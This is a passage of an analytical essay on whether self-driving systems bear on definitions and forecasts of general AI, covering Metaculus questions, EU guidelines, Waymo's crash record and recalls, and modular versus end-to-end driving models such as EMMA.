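| Forecast date | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person | A two-hour Turing test with expert questioning, using text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test |
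| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical action | None | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |

The forecasts are about four years apart, but robotics may not account for the whole gap, because the later question also has a harder conversation test and different tests of knowledge and programming. The earlier question also requires learning a video game from limited practice, which the later one does not. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would need a third question identical to the later one but without the model car requirement.

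Neither example system would qualify under either question. The text-only model can't read images of exam pages or see the video game, and even the "weakly general" question requires sight. The driving stack fails every test, including the physical one, because it controls a car and has no hands to assemble a model. It would also fail Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention, because it would need hands to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

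Both Metaculus questions also require a single, unified system. This excludes the simplest form of a society of specialists, a bundle of separate programs each specialised in one of the tests, even if together they passed every test.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

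The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, give an indicative test in two parts. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about three times that much computation. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so can do a wide range of tasks.

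A large text-only model easily passes this test, but a driving stack whose only outputs are steering and acceleration fails, no matter how much computation went into training it. The stack's many sensors don't help it because the test depends on outputs, and physical action doesn't count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* differs by including several models that control robots.

Waymo's simulator is harder to classify. It can generate video from a written description, so it would meet both parts of the Commission's indicative test if its training took enough computation. But it produces only scenes for testing driving software. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that passes the test still isn't general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Waymo could make a similar argument about its simulator, although Genie 3, the model Waymo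 adapted to build it, has a much broader range of uses.

### Disputes that a fixed definition would settle

Some arguments about whether AI is close to general intelligence would end if people agreed on a definition. Musk expects AGI in the form of a humanoid robot, but Optimus's hands would score no points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The Metaculus question that includes the model car does require hands or something like them. A model can match people at learning the ARC-AGI-3 games while forecasters still don't expect a general system until 2032, because the two standards cover different abilities.

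Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must already be able to perform a task or only be able to learn it, and this disagreement is partly a matter of words. Goldfeder and colleagues use this distinction to sort definitions, placing Chollet's under learning and OpenAI's under performance. But even if everyone chose learning, they could still disagree about whether training on more and more data produces a system that learns quickly. Astra's results are evidence that such training can do so for one kind of game, but they don't establish the same for physical skills.

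These definitions rate each system on its own and don't measure what it contributes to other systems. A driving stack could therefore score zero even if its recordings helped a general model pass the tests of physical understanding. Someone who thinks those tests should be worth 50 points instead of 5 would care more about passing them, but the weighting doesn't affect whether the recordings helped.

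The same applies to modalities. A text-only model that learns to hear and speak can gain up to 12 points under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues (10 for hearing and 2 for remembering sounds) without getting better at mathematics. If its mathematics also improves, then under any definition the new modality has changed what the model can do with text.

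## Whether driving itself requires general intelligence

Existing driving stacks score badly on every definition of generality, but none of them can drive everywhere a person can. Some people think a stack that could do this would have to be generally intelligent. They call full self-driving "AGI-complete", meaning that nobody can solve it without AGI.

The term "complete" comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if programmers can convert every other problem in the class into it, so that solving it solves them all. Driving isn't complete in this strict sense, since nobody knows how to convert tasks such as preparing a tax return into driving problems. The looser claim is that driving requires so many human abilities that only a generally intelligent system would have them all.

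### The case that driving needs AGI

The argument that driving requires general intelligence rests on rare situations. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a forum post, accepts that current systems can follow lanes and avoid obstacles, and that Waymo can operate in some cities. But on an arbitrary road, people might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to steal its cargo, and a sinkhole or landslide might block the way. The post argues that a car that only followed rules would handle such events much worse than a person would.

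Driving is also difficult because drivers have to judge other people's intentions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls driving a social behaviour. Drivers wave each other through junctions and look at faces to judge what someone is about to do. On a Californian freeway, Hogan met his first "rolling roadblock", a police car weaving across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. He didn't know what it was, but he guessed that the officer didn't want anyone to pass, and stayed back. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, a Waymo car behind a similar roadblock in November 2026 tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

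Hogan handled something new by using what he knew about police officers, most of which he had presumably not learned from driving. This is good evidence that general knowledge helps a driver, but not that driving requires it. A car that never overtook a police vehicle with flashing lights would have behaved as well as Hogan without knowing what a roadblock is for. The AGI-complete claim is true only if such situations are so numerous and varied that no manageable set of learned habits covers them. Nobody has shown this, and Hogan himself expects Waymo to solve these situations one at a time, "recall by recall".

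Some of the forum post's examples also require more than human drivers can manage. A driver who reaches a sinkhole or is boxed in by thieves is stuck too. People have an advantage afterwards, but it comes from things other than driving, such as getting out, asking what is going on or dragging a branch off the road.

### Brooks's inference

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks argued that an AGI with human abilities ought to be able to drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and he thought it was much further. In a survey of 18 experts whose average forecast was 2099, he had answered 2200.

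If *D* is the date when machines can first drive anywhere a person can, and *A* is the date of the first AGI, then

*D* ≤ *A*,

because an AGI would be able to drive on the day it arrived. With *D* between 2049 and 2069, *A* can't be earlier than 2049. The step is valid, so any mistake must be in the premises.

Whether an AGI must be able to drive depends on how AGI is defined. It must if the definition requires it to do physical jobs, but a system could score 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition without ever controlling a car.

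Urmson's forecast of 30 to 50 years is the weaker premise. The sentence Brooks quoted was about how long driverless cars would take to spread, which depends on factories, laws and how long people keep their old cars. A reader pointed out under the essay that Urmson also expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within about five years. Brooks replied, perhaps correctly, that these would be limited services and that the 30 to 50 years referred to Level 5. On the industry's automation scale, a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere a person could, while a Level 4 car does so only in certain places and conditions.

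The forecast also isn't independent of the question Brooks wanted to answer. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 must expect machines to be able to drive anywhere by then, since the AGI could do it, and so will reject Urmson's forecast. The argument should persuade only people who trust driving experts' forecasts more than their own view of AGI.

Brooks was far more accurate about the near future. Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020, while Brooks correctly predicted none. Brooks set three conditions for a real autonomous taxi: no safety driver, members of the public choosing the destination and paying, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. By his account, no service met the first condition in 2019. Waymo now meets all three in 14 cities, though Brooks also expected such a taxi to go anywhere an ordinary one can.

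Brooks's argument assumes only that every AGI could drive. It is easy to confuse with the AGI-complete claim, which is the converse, that everything able to drive is an AGI. Brooks denied that a self-driving car needs human-level general intelligence, though he was unsure about Level 5. If machines did learn to drive anywhere, his argument would no longer put a lower bound on the date of AGI, but it wouldn't imply that AGI was close.

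### Marcus's version

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion after learning how much Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, relied on remote staff. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he distinguished cars that drive themselves from cars that a person supervises, either from the driver's seat or from a call centre. He thought most companies were nearer to supervised driving, which he said had "literally nothing to do with AGI". He argued that if true self-driving was still this hard after more than $100 billion and enormous amounts of data, hopes of AGI soon were probably "wildly unrealistic".

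Marcus's argument, unlike Brooks's, is only about probability. He attributes the difficulty of automating driving to outliers, the unusual cases that machine learning handles badly. An AGI would encounter outliers in every field, so it should be harder to build than a car that encounters them only on the road. This inference is reasonable if the two projects fail for the same reason. But driving is also slow to automate because mistakes can kill people, the computer has to fit in the car, and expanding the service requires more vehicles. These problems are all smaller for an AI that writes contracts.

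Marcus also expected people to regard the whole industry as an "epic fail" within a few years. General Motors did give up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars. Marcus's complaint that he knew of no company that had published detailed figures on driving without remote help has held up better. Waymo's crash statistics cover all miles with nobody at the wheel, whether or not someone helped remotely. How often the cars receive that help would be a better measure of how close they are to driving alone than the number of cars or miles.

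### Karpathy's march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used driving as a case study of how automation comes into real-world use. He said a Waymo car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and he had thought the product was close to ready. A truck built at Carnegie Mellon University had already driven itself on roads in 1986.

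Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 per cent is two, and 99.9 per cent is three, so each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. He claimed that every nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three in his five years there, or roughly two years for each. At that pace, a system that works 99 per cent of the time would need seven to ten more years to fail only once in a million attempts.

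This is a rule of thumb from one person's experience, and it may be too optimistic for driving. To record 100 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles, and an event ten times rarer takes about a billion. The cost of each additional nine of reliability therefore stays level only if data becomes much cheaper or the system needs fewer examples of each new kind of event. General knowledge could reduce the number of examples needed, which would make general models useful for driving even if driving doesn't require AGI.

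Patel raised a related objection, suggesting that much of the decade went on basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Putting AI into a new job might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to another city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and it isn't clear how much they can provide without further work. He agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, but thought the comparison with self-driving held for important software, where one error can leak millions of people's personal data.

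Karpathy's argument is about the gap between a demonstration and a dependable product, so it would apply even if driving took very little intelligence. It is a reason to expect years between the first AI that can do most jobs in a test and the first that employers can leave to do them unsupervised. Which of these counts as AGI depends on the definition.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost all of them after Brooks and Marcus made their arguments. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas.

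| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it. Its advantage is largest where a driver has to notice something in time. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected of human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. The advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), perhaps because a careful driver can do little about the car behind.

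Waymo completes 99.99993 per cent of its miles without an injury crash, compared with 99.9996 per cent for human drivers. In Karpathy's terms, Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine ahead.

Waymo calculated these figures itself. Its crash counts come from reports it must legally file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, with more weight given to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that go unreported to police. It doesn't adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which probably favours the human drivers.

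In 2025 the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published Waymo's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles. In that study Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions. The later figures use the same methods, but not all of them have been peer reviewed. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

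The human baseline includes all drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. That is the right baseline for public safety, but a sober, attentive driver would be a better standard for judging how well the software drives. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the five areas get hardly any snow.

Even with these limits, the record is strong evidence against the claim that driving in a city requires AGI. Waymo's software can only drive, yet it injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. Someone who still holds the claim can raise two objections, both partly true: that Waymo avoids the parts of driving that need general intelligence, or that people supply that intelligence from elsewhere.

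### What stands in for general intelligence

Where it can, Waymo gives its cars more information instead of relying on more inference. A driver in a strange town has to work out from a few glances which lane turns left, while a Waymo car can find the lane in its detailed map. Lidar measures the distance to a parked lorry, so the car doesn't have to estimate it from how big the lorry looks. Waymo told Axios that its models could perceive their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, and that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensing or a missing map.

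Companies can avoid other problems by restricting where and when their cars drive. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road and then drive into the water, it first restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps. Engineers can make such changes within days, without training the driving software to handle water.

A self-driving car can also stop when it can't resolve a hard situation. At 25 miles an hour, this usually causes only a delay, though stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

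The last substitute for general intelligence in the car is the general intelligence of remote staff. A car that can't determine which lane to use can send a request to a person, who picks one or draws a path for it. Karpathy suspects that this happens more than passengers realise, and said that the companies had moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them". He also said that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

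San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 exposed a weakness in relying on human help. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that so many had asked at once that answers were slow. Human help works well when a few cars need it at a time, but it works worst when a crisis affects the whole fleet, which is when improvisation matters most.

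### School buses, closed lanes and an officer's signal

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped correctly and then set off too early. The same passage mentions that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses, which suggests that this aim, though sensible, may have interfered with waiting for the lights to go off. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, one of them while a pupil was crossing the road, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

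Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened since. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. It took at least two attempts to get the cars to follow the rule against passing stopped school buses, one of the plainest rules of the road. Human drivers also break this rule, but none of this includes a rate for them, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse.

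Roadworks followed a similar course. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car might fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. According to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, three cars entered the same construction zone on 5 November, and the attempt to pass the police roadblock came a day later.

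California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". By 18 November the company had suspended freeway rides in every market (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). It recalled all 4,488 cars and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. The closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have appeared in Waymo's crash statistics even if those covered freeways.

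A second recall on the same day, which followed a crash in May, concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline and reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

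This last failure is the most revealing because the car had evidently read the gesture correctly, which people usually expect to be the hard part. It failed to apply something a child understands, that an instruction still holds when you can no longer see the person who gave it. Waymo may well have fixed that mistake, but the school buses and the roadworks show that a fix for some cases doesn't always cover the next ones. This is the strongest support for the AGI-complete claim in Waymo's record, because a system with a better general grasp of what officers, cones and stop signs are for might not need so many separate corrections.

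### Driving in a mapped city and driving anywhere

The record of Waymo's Level 4 service shows that driving at that level doesn't require AGI, at least with some human help. Level 5 is the harder case, and what achieving it would show about the need for AGI depends on how a company did it.

A self-driving service could expand by adding cities until its maps cover nearly every road. Because each new place would have had its own preparation, this wide coverage would be weak evidence of how well the software handles unfamiliar places. By Chollet's measure, such a system might be no more intelligent than today's, because its extra skill came from extra experience. A car that drove well in a country it had no data from, without a detailed map or remote staff, would be much better evidence of generality.

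Engineers can test this before any system reaches Level 5. They could take a stack to an unmapped town, switch off remote help, put a safety driver at the wheel, and count the miles it covers before it gets stuck or the safety driver has to take over. The same count for people driving in the town for the first time would give a fair baseline. If the stack did as well as these visitors in many towns with different customs, it would have at least one important part of general intelligence, the ability to handle new situations, within the limits of driving.

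A system that drove perfectly still couldn't do accounts, so it wouldn't be an AGI under any definition based on a wide range of tasks. This makes the second half of the AGI-complete claim, that solving driving would deliver AGI, less plausible than the first. It could be true only if building an excellent driver required building something that could also learn accountancy. Waymo's use of Gemini for rare situations makes this somewhat plausible, but the car gets only the part of Gemini that Waymo has adapted to driving.

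### What the lag behind language models reveals

Language models could solve olympiad mathematics by 2025, but in late 2026 the leading robotaxi company can't use freeways. Many people take this as a sign that AGI is further off than the models' mathematical ability suggests.

The strength of that evidence depends on how much likelier the lag is if AGI is far away than if it is near. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally probable, and would expect a lag like this with a probability of 80 per cent if AGI is far off and 60 per cent if it is near. The chance that AGI is far off then rises from 50 to

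0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the second probability shouldn't be very low. Even if AGI were close, robotaxis would still need regulators' permission. Companies would also have to build the cars and show they were safe, whereas a language model can make a mistake in a proof and try again. Work on driving software also began long before today's general models existed, so part of the lag reflects how hard the job was with older methods.

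The lag is better evidence about reliability. A model that usually succeeds on hard problems may still fail orders of magnitude too often for an employer to use it unsupervised, and exam results don't measure reliability at that level. The lag also fits Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, so a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show that a model can do whatever the average driver can.

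A more direct test is whether a general model can learn to drive in some tens of hours of practice, as a system that could learn any human job about as fast as a person should be able to. By Waymo's account, today's vision-language models can't yet drive on their own. If a general model learned that quickly, it would be much stronger evidence that AGI was near than another hundred million miles from a robotaxi fleet.

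## Modular and end-to-end driving systems, and what each could pass on

A general model that learned to drive in some tens of hours would be drawing on earlier learning. Transfer in the other direction, from a driving stack to another system, depends partly on the stack's design, which determines where the skill is stored and whether anyone can extract it.

A modular system has separately built parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers define what each part passes to the next. An end-to-end system is a single network trained to turn sensor input into driving output. Most companies now use something in between.

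### A cyclist and a parked van in a modular stack

Suppose a car is approaching a van parked across a cycle lane, and a cyclist is about to swerve out around it. Vanhoucke's slides divide the driver's job into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do?

In a modular stack, perception matches the sensor readings to a map to locate the car, then produces a list of objects. A typical entry has a label, such as "cyclist", and seven numbers: three for the object's position, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. Prediction takes the list and returns possible paths with probabilities, perhaps 70 per cent that the cyclist brakes behind the van and 30 per cent that she pulls out. Planning uses these paths to choose one for the car, which here means slowing down and moving left. Control turns that path into steering and braking.

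Each handover can lose information. If the cyclist glances over her shoulder, a human driver will guess that she is about to pull out. The cameras record the glance, but the list has no entry for it, so the prediction module never receives it. Engineers could add entries for the glance, a wobble of the front wheel, and the van's door starting to open, but Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving.

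Errors also accumulate. Suppose each of the four modules does its job well enough in 99.9 per cent of scenes like this one, the failures are independent, and any one of them spoils the result. The whole stack then succeeds in

0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6 per cent

of scenes, so it fails four times in a thousand instead of once. To get the whole stack to 99.9 per cent, engineers would need each module to reach about 99.975 per cent.

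The car can also drive unsafely when no module has clearly failed. Perception might place the cyclist 20 centimetres too far from the car, prediction might underestimate her swerve by 30, and planning and control might each bring the car 10 centimetres too close. Together these errors use up 70 centimetres of a planned one-metre gap. Such errors would often partly cancel out, but engineers who test each module separately may miss the cases where they add up.

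### The same scene in one network

An end-to-end network takes in camera frames and outputs either a path or steering and acceleration commands. Its layers pass along lists of numbers to which no engineer has assigned a meaning. During training, an algorithm compares the network's path with the one a human driver took, works out how much each parameter contributed to the difference, and adjusts them all. If human drivers tend to slow down when a cyclist looks back, the network can learn to respond to a turned head without anyone labelling turned heads in the data.

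The disadvantage of an end-to-end system is that engineers can't easily tell why the car did something. If it passes too close to a cyclist, the network may have failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop, or treated a small gap as acceptable. In a modular stack, an engineer can check whether she was on the list of detected objects. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has said that the company used to prefer modules because they were much easier to debug.

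Correcting one fault is also harder when every behaviour depends on the same parameters. According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Tesla's updates often improve the system overall but make some behaviours worse. Electrek gives no figures, but such regressions would make sense if retraining to fix one behaviour can disturb others.

### Compounding error in imitation

Human drivers rarely get dangerously close to parked vans, so a network that learns by copying recordings of their driving has few examples of how to recover. If the network drifts towards a van, it enters a situation its training barely covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake. A modular stack has the same problem if its planner learns by copying people.

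Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, from earlier work by two of them. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive and *ε* the chance that the network chooses differently from the expert, measured in situations the expert met. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. Then

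*J*(network) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*.

One factor of *T* is there because the network can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps of driving.

Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions. Over ten seconds, *T* is 100, and under the bound the network can do worse than the expert by at most the equivalent of one completely wrong decision. Over 20 seconds the limit is four such decisions, and over 40 seconds it is 16. If mistakes didn't compound, the limits would be 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

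The bound describes the worst case. Some problems reach quadratic growth, but a car that drifts slightly on an empty road can often steer back.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a network on the expert's driving. They then let the network drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add these answers to the original data, train a new network on everything, and repeat. The later networks therefore learn from the kinds of situation that their own mistakes produce.

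With enough rounds, the procedure finds a network for which

*J*(network) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uTε* + a constant,

where *ε* is now the lowest average error that any one network of the chosen type could achieve on the situations collected. The number *u* is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can quickly put things right, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But when a mistake can't be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger therefore helps more with a gradual drift towards the van than with a sudden swerve into the cyclist.

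Driving companies now use methods similar to DAgger. Waymo uses an automated critic to flag poor driving in its driverless trips, generates better alternatives and trains its software on them. Like DAgger, this teaches the software what to do in situations its own driving led to. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation.

Waymo and Tesla disagree about the value of supervised driving. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over new situations. But a supervised Tesla also collects data while its network drives, and a driver who takes over provides an expert's correction at a useful moment, much as in DAgger. The recording can't show how the network would have handled the situation if the driver hadn't intervened.

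### The argument for splitting the task

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argues that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more examples than one built from meaningful parts. That would favour splitting a system into modules, even though each extra module adds another way to fail, as in the four-module example.

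Their argument starts with testing. Suppose a car is allowed to fail at most once in a million scenes. If its true failure rate is twice that, engineers will on average have to watch it through half a million scenes to see one failure. If they test the system only as a whole, checking for a failure rate of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples. Training such a system probably takes far more examples.

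Suppose the car hits a cyclist only if she is in a dangerous position and the detector misses her. If the detector misses one cyclist in a thousand, and a cyclist is in a dangerous position in one scene in a thousand, both happen at most once in a million scenes. This assumes that the detector is no worse with cyclists in dangerous positions than with others, which is plausible because nearby objects are easier to detect. Engineers can estimate each rate separately with far fewer than a million examples. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, if the detector is tested on about 12,000 cyclists and misses none, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand.

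Backups reduce the risk further. If an accident requires *k* separate failures with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, then

P(accident) ≤ *c*ᵏ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where *c* measures how far the failures are from being independent. If they are fully independent, *c* is 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an example with three failures, each with a probability of one in a million, and a *c* of 1.1. The chance of all three at once is then about one in 10¹⁸.

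This is consistent with the four-module calculation, which described a car that drives well only if every module works. Here the car crashes only if everything fails, and real stacks contain both arrangements.

The result depends heavily on *c*. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one cyclist in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same cyclist one time in a million. But if vans hide some cyclists from both sensors, the radar may miss half of the cyclists that the camera misses. The two then fail together one time in 2,000, so *c* is 500. Checking that *c* is small requires many examples in which the first sensor has already failed, and collecting them takes much of the effort that the method was meant to avoid.

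A second difficulty is that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, in their bound for the whole system, assume that the chance of the car failing while every part works is close to zero, like the chance of a tyre bursting. Missing the cyclist's glance is a failure of this kind. The detector can find her and the prediction module can make a sensible guess from the list, but the car can still get it wrong because the list left out the glance.

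More recent theory also gives some support to splitting a driving system into modules, although it concerns a similar choice in models that reason in steps, like language models. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares showing a learner every intermediate step with showing it only the final answer. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the learner sees only the answer, but doesn't depend on the number of steps if it sees them all. In driving, the intermediate steps would be labelled objects and predicted paths.

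Splitting a task into steps can also waste effort. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an example in which the individual step is hard to learn, but two steps together always produce the same result and so need no training examples. Similarly, a car that stops for any large object in its path doesn't need to distinguish a sofa from a fridge, so teaching it the difference would not improve its driving.

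### From ALVINN to EMMA

End-to-end driving is older than most of the modular stacks it now competes with. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a shallow neural network that steered a vehicle along a road. In 2016 NVIDIA did the same with DAVE-2, a deeper network trained on camera images and a human driver's steering. To teach the network to correct drift, NVIDIA's engineers added views from cameras mounted to the left and right, paired with the steering that would bring the car back to the centre.

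UniAD, a 2023 research system, kept recognisable modules for perception and prediction but trained them together with the planner, so they could learn to pass on whatever was useful for planning.

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) went back to a single network, this time by fine-tuning a general model, the smallest version of Gemini, to drive. Apart from the camera images, all its inputs and outputs are ordinary text, including the car's future positions. In one example, the answer begins "0.83, 0.01", which means 83 centimetres ahead and one centimetre to the side, and continues with a new position every 0.2 seconds. The predicted position after five seconds is nearly 32 metres ahead.

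Hwang and colleagues wrote positions as plain text so that EMMA could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had learned. Giving each position its own special token would have made the answers shorter. Some evidence suggests that their choice worked. When the model described lanes with brackets, semicolons and the word "and", instead of as a bare string of numbers, its lane scores improved by up to 10 per cent. They attribute the improvement to Gemini's training on language.

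The planning test used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes. Each system received two seconds of a recorded drive and predicted the car's positions over the next three seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

| System | Average error (metres) |
|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 |
| EMMA without Gemini's pretraining | 0.37 |
| Ego-MLP, a simple network given only the car's own motion | 0.35 |
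| EMMA | 0.32 |
| EMMA with further pretraining on Waymo's recordings | 0.29 |

Gemini's pretraining reduced EMMA's error by about 14 per cent. This is a fairly clean measurement of transfer from a general model to driving, because the network and the driving data were the same with and without it. But nuScenes is a poor test of driving. Ego-MLP, which receives no information about the road, had an error within three centimetres of EMMA's. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the scenes can be solved just by continuing the car's previous motion.

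In a harder test on Waymo's own data, EMMA had to predict five seconds ahead. It was off by 0.68 metres, slightly better than one of Waymo's specialised models (0.70) and worse than another (0.63). Pretraining on 24 million of Waymo's driving scenes reduced the error to 0.61 metres, and having the model write out its reasoning reduced it to 0.54. So EMMA needed a large amount of driving data, as well as Gemini's knowledge, to beat the best specialised model.

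The written reasoning covers the scene, the important objects, what they are likely to do and a general decision such as "keep speed, then brake". In a separate experiment, written reasoning improved planning by 6.7 per cent. Describing the scene made no difference by itself, while stating the decision added 3.0 per cent. Whether EMMA wrote its reasons before or after the path also made no significant difference. This makes the reasons less useful as an explanation of the path, since reasons written afterwards can't have produced it. The gain may come from training on explanations rather than reasoning during the drive.

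EMMA is a research model, and Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using it in a car:

- It processes at most four frames at a time, so it has hardly any memory of what happened earlier.
- It can't use lidar or radar.
- It can list objects as well as a path, but nothing guarantees that the two will agree.
- It is slow. A version they had optimised for speed produced three outputs a second, during which a car at 25 miles an hour travels almost four metres between one output and the next.

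Writing positions as text may also make them less precise. *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models judge distances badly because they learn mostly from flat images and process numbers digit by digit.

In the planning tests, EMMA only predicted paths for recorded drives. If it chose a path too close to a van, the next recording still began with the car in a safe place. The scores therefore don't show whether its errors would compound on a real road. To find out, engineers would need to simulate what every camera would record after each of EMMA's choices, which Hwang and colleagues say is expensive.

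### Tesla, NVIDIA and Waymo today

According to Understanding AI, Elluswamy said Tesla replaced its modules with a single network because "codifying human values was really difficult". He may have been thinking of choices such as whether a car behind a cyclist should wait and hold up traffic or pass with a smaller gap. An engineer would have to specify how many seconds of delay justify passing how many centimetres closer, while a network can learn the trade-off from how people drive.

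Sun and colleagues divide driving systems that use vision-language models into two types. In a unified system, such as EMMA, the model writes the path itself. In a dual system, it gives general guidance to a separate planner. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a family of driving models released in January 2026, combines features of both. It writes out reasons for a manoeuvre, and a dedicated part of the network then generates the path. Anyone can download the model, so outsiders can study what it learned from driving, which they can't do with Tesla's or Waymo's models.

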